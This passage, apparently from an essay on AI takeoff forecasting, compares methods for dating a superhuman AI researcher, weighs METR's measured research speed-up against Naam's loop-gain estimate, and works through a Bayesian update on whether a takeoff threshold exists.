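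| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

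The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from AI's help but still give dates in 2027 or 2028. A forecaster can therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher soon without believing that a takeoff has started or ever will. The update's title places the intelligence explosion in 2027. That forecast also depends on such a researcher setting off an explosion, and Davidson is less confident that one would than Lifland and colleagues are.

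The February 2027 estimate is the least secure. If even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to what METR found, keeping only the matching runs discards at least 24 of every 25. The remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the estimate later.

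The group's November estimate also appears to conflict with its earlier results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if AI speeds up research more at a given level of capability than the scenario assumed. Davidson's large update on the labour stage is consistent with this explanation.

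### Does METR's finding contradict Naam?

Naam published his sceptical estimate on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's report. He wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and METR found none. But he also estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and METR's finding is directly relevant to that estimate.

Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. METR's central figures imply a gain of about 0.42 at Anthropic, where the loop would need to be only about 2.4 times stronger to reach a gain of 1. Anthropic's gain would be 0.2 if its overall pace had risen only about 1.3-fold, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration. A 1.3-fold rise is the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it, so its finding makes Naam's estimate unlikely for Anthropic but does not exclude it.

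His estimate could still be right for the industry as a whole, since METR studied only one company. Lorica also notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. This supports Naam's argument that real research is harder than benchmarks. Naam and Cotra agree that research keeps getting harder and that researchers may need better AI just to maintain the pace. They disagree about whether AI will speed research up more than the growing difficulty slows it down, and METR's measurement doesn't settle that question.

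Naam's main conclusion, that the loop does not yet sustain itself, also holds. A loop gain of 0.42 is below one, and METR has not shown that the gain is higher. However, the margin of safety is smaller. If the gain doubled every year, it would take 2.3 to 3.3 years to reach one from Naam's estimate, but only about 15 months from 0.42.

The host of the blog that published Naam's article is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman at most things soon even without one. Even strong evidence against a takeoff would do little to reassure someone who shares that view.

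### Surveys and track records

Thorstad cites a 2016 survey of authors at two leading machine learning conferences, taken before the recent acceleration in AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a weaker form of the intelligence explosion argument a probability above 40%. Many researchers therefore seem to have expected self-improvement to speed up progress, but not to lead to superintelligence very quickly.

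Preliminary results from a 2022 survey were similar, and in 2023, 53% of respondents thought an explosive feedback loop at least as likely as not. The questions differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the surveys show no sign that seven years without a takeoff made researchers much more sceptical. That is reasonable if they had expected any takeoff to begin near human-level AI. The surveys are still weak evidence about takeoff, because researchers who know how to train a model may not know how strong the feedback loop is.

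Forecasters can badly misjudge timing. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed his reasons for expecting very fast progress that year. He had thought that models might by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but the best model reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. Task lengths had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, so progress was only about 50% faster, with no very large jump. This was one reason he pushed back his forecast for full automation. About six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours.

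The lack of a jump was evidence that progress would be slower in the short run, but it was little evidence about the following year. The AI Futures Project also expected benchmark results too soon and expected research to accelerate too late.

These forecasts were about when AI would reach some level of capability, so they don't show who is good at forecasting takeoff. A person could predict every date correctly and still be wrong about whether any of those levels sets off a takeoff. But the errors are another reason to attach probabilities to capability levels instead of calendar years.

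Stating forecasts in a common unit would also help. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, measures progress between two models in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold. A forecast of how fast this number will rise can be shown to be wrong, which is harder to do with a forecast of "an explosion" because the forecaster can dispute what the word means.

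### One update in numbers

The example below combines the quiet and the acceleration in a single calculation. The numbers are illustrative. A forecaster considers three hypotheses:

- **Never:** no capability level sets off a takeoff.
- **Late threshold:** takeoff begins near full automation of AI R&D.
- **Early threshold:** takeoff begins at a much lower level, most likely one that AI has already passed.

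The forecaster gives a prior of 0.4 to there being no takeoff threshold, 0.4 to a late threshold and 0.2 to an early one. With no threshold or a late one, the absence of a takeoff so far was certain, so its likelihood is 1. With an early threshold, the forecaster gives it a likelihood of 0.25, because the takeoff might be slow to become visible. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.85, gives posteriors of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

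The forecaster then learns that AI research at a leading company has become twice as fast. The first step already counted the absence of a takeoff, so the new likelihoods must be the probabilities of this acceleration given that no takeoff has appeared. Suppose they are 0.2 if there is no threshold, 0.4 if there is a late one and 0.2 if there is an early one. A late threshold gets the highest figure because AI would probably speed up research a good deal on the way to full automation. If there is no threshold, AI's help might have stayed small. If there is an early one, a loop strong enough to double the pace would probably have already produced a visible takeoff.

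| Hypothesis | Prior | After no takeoff | After a twofold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Late threshold | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Early threshold | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Some threshold | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The absence of a takeoff so far lowers the probability that a threshold exists from 60% to 53%, but the acceleration raises it to 68%. An early threshold is almost ruled out, so nearly all the remaining probability of a threshold is for one that AI would not yet have reached.

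The rise depends mainly on how strongly the "never" hypothesis predicted the acceleration. The next table changes only that likelihood.

| Probability of the acceleration if there is no threshold | Final belief in some threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 41% |

The acceleration raises belief in a threshold only if its probability under "never" is below about 0.38. That figure is its average probability under the two threshold hypotheses, weighted by how probable each was after the quiet. Sceptics therefore need to say which version of "never" they hold. If they expected AI to speed up research by only 11% to 25%, as Naam's estimate implies, a doubling should have surprised them, and a low figure such as 0.1 is appropriate. If they expected AI to double or triple the pace before a bottleneck stopped it, they could reasonably use 0.6, and the acceleration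 would lower their belief in a threshold from 53% to 41%.

The forecaster should also allow for METR being wrong. If no twofold acceleration occurred, the same likelihoods would give a threshold a 47% probability. If there is a 20% chance of that, the weighted average is 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 47%, or about 64%.
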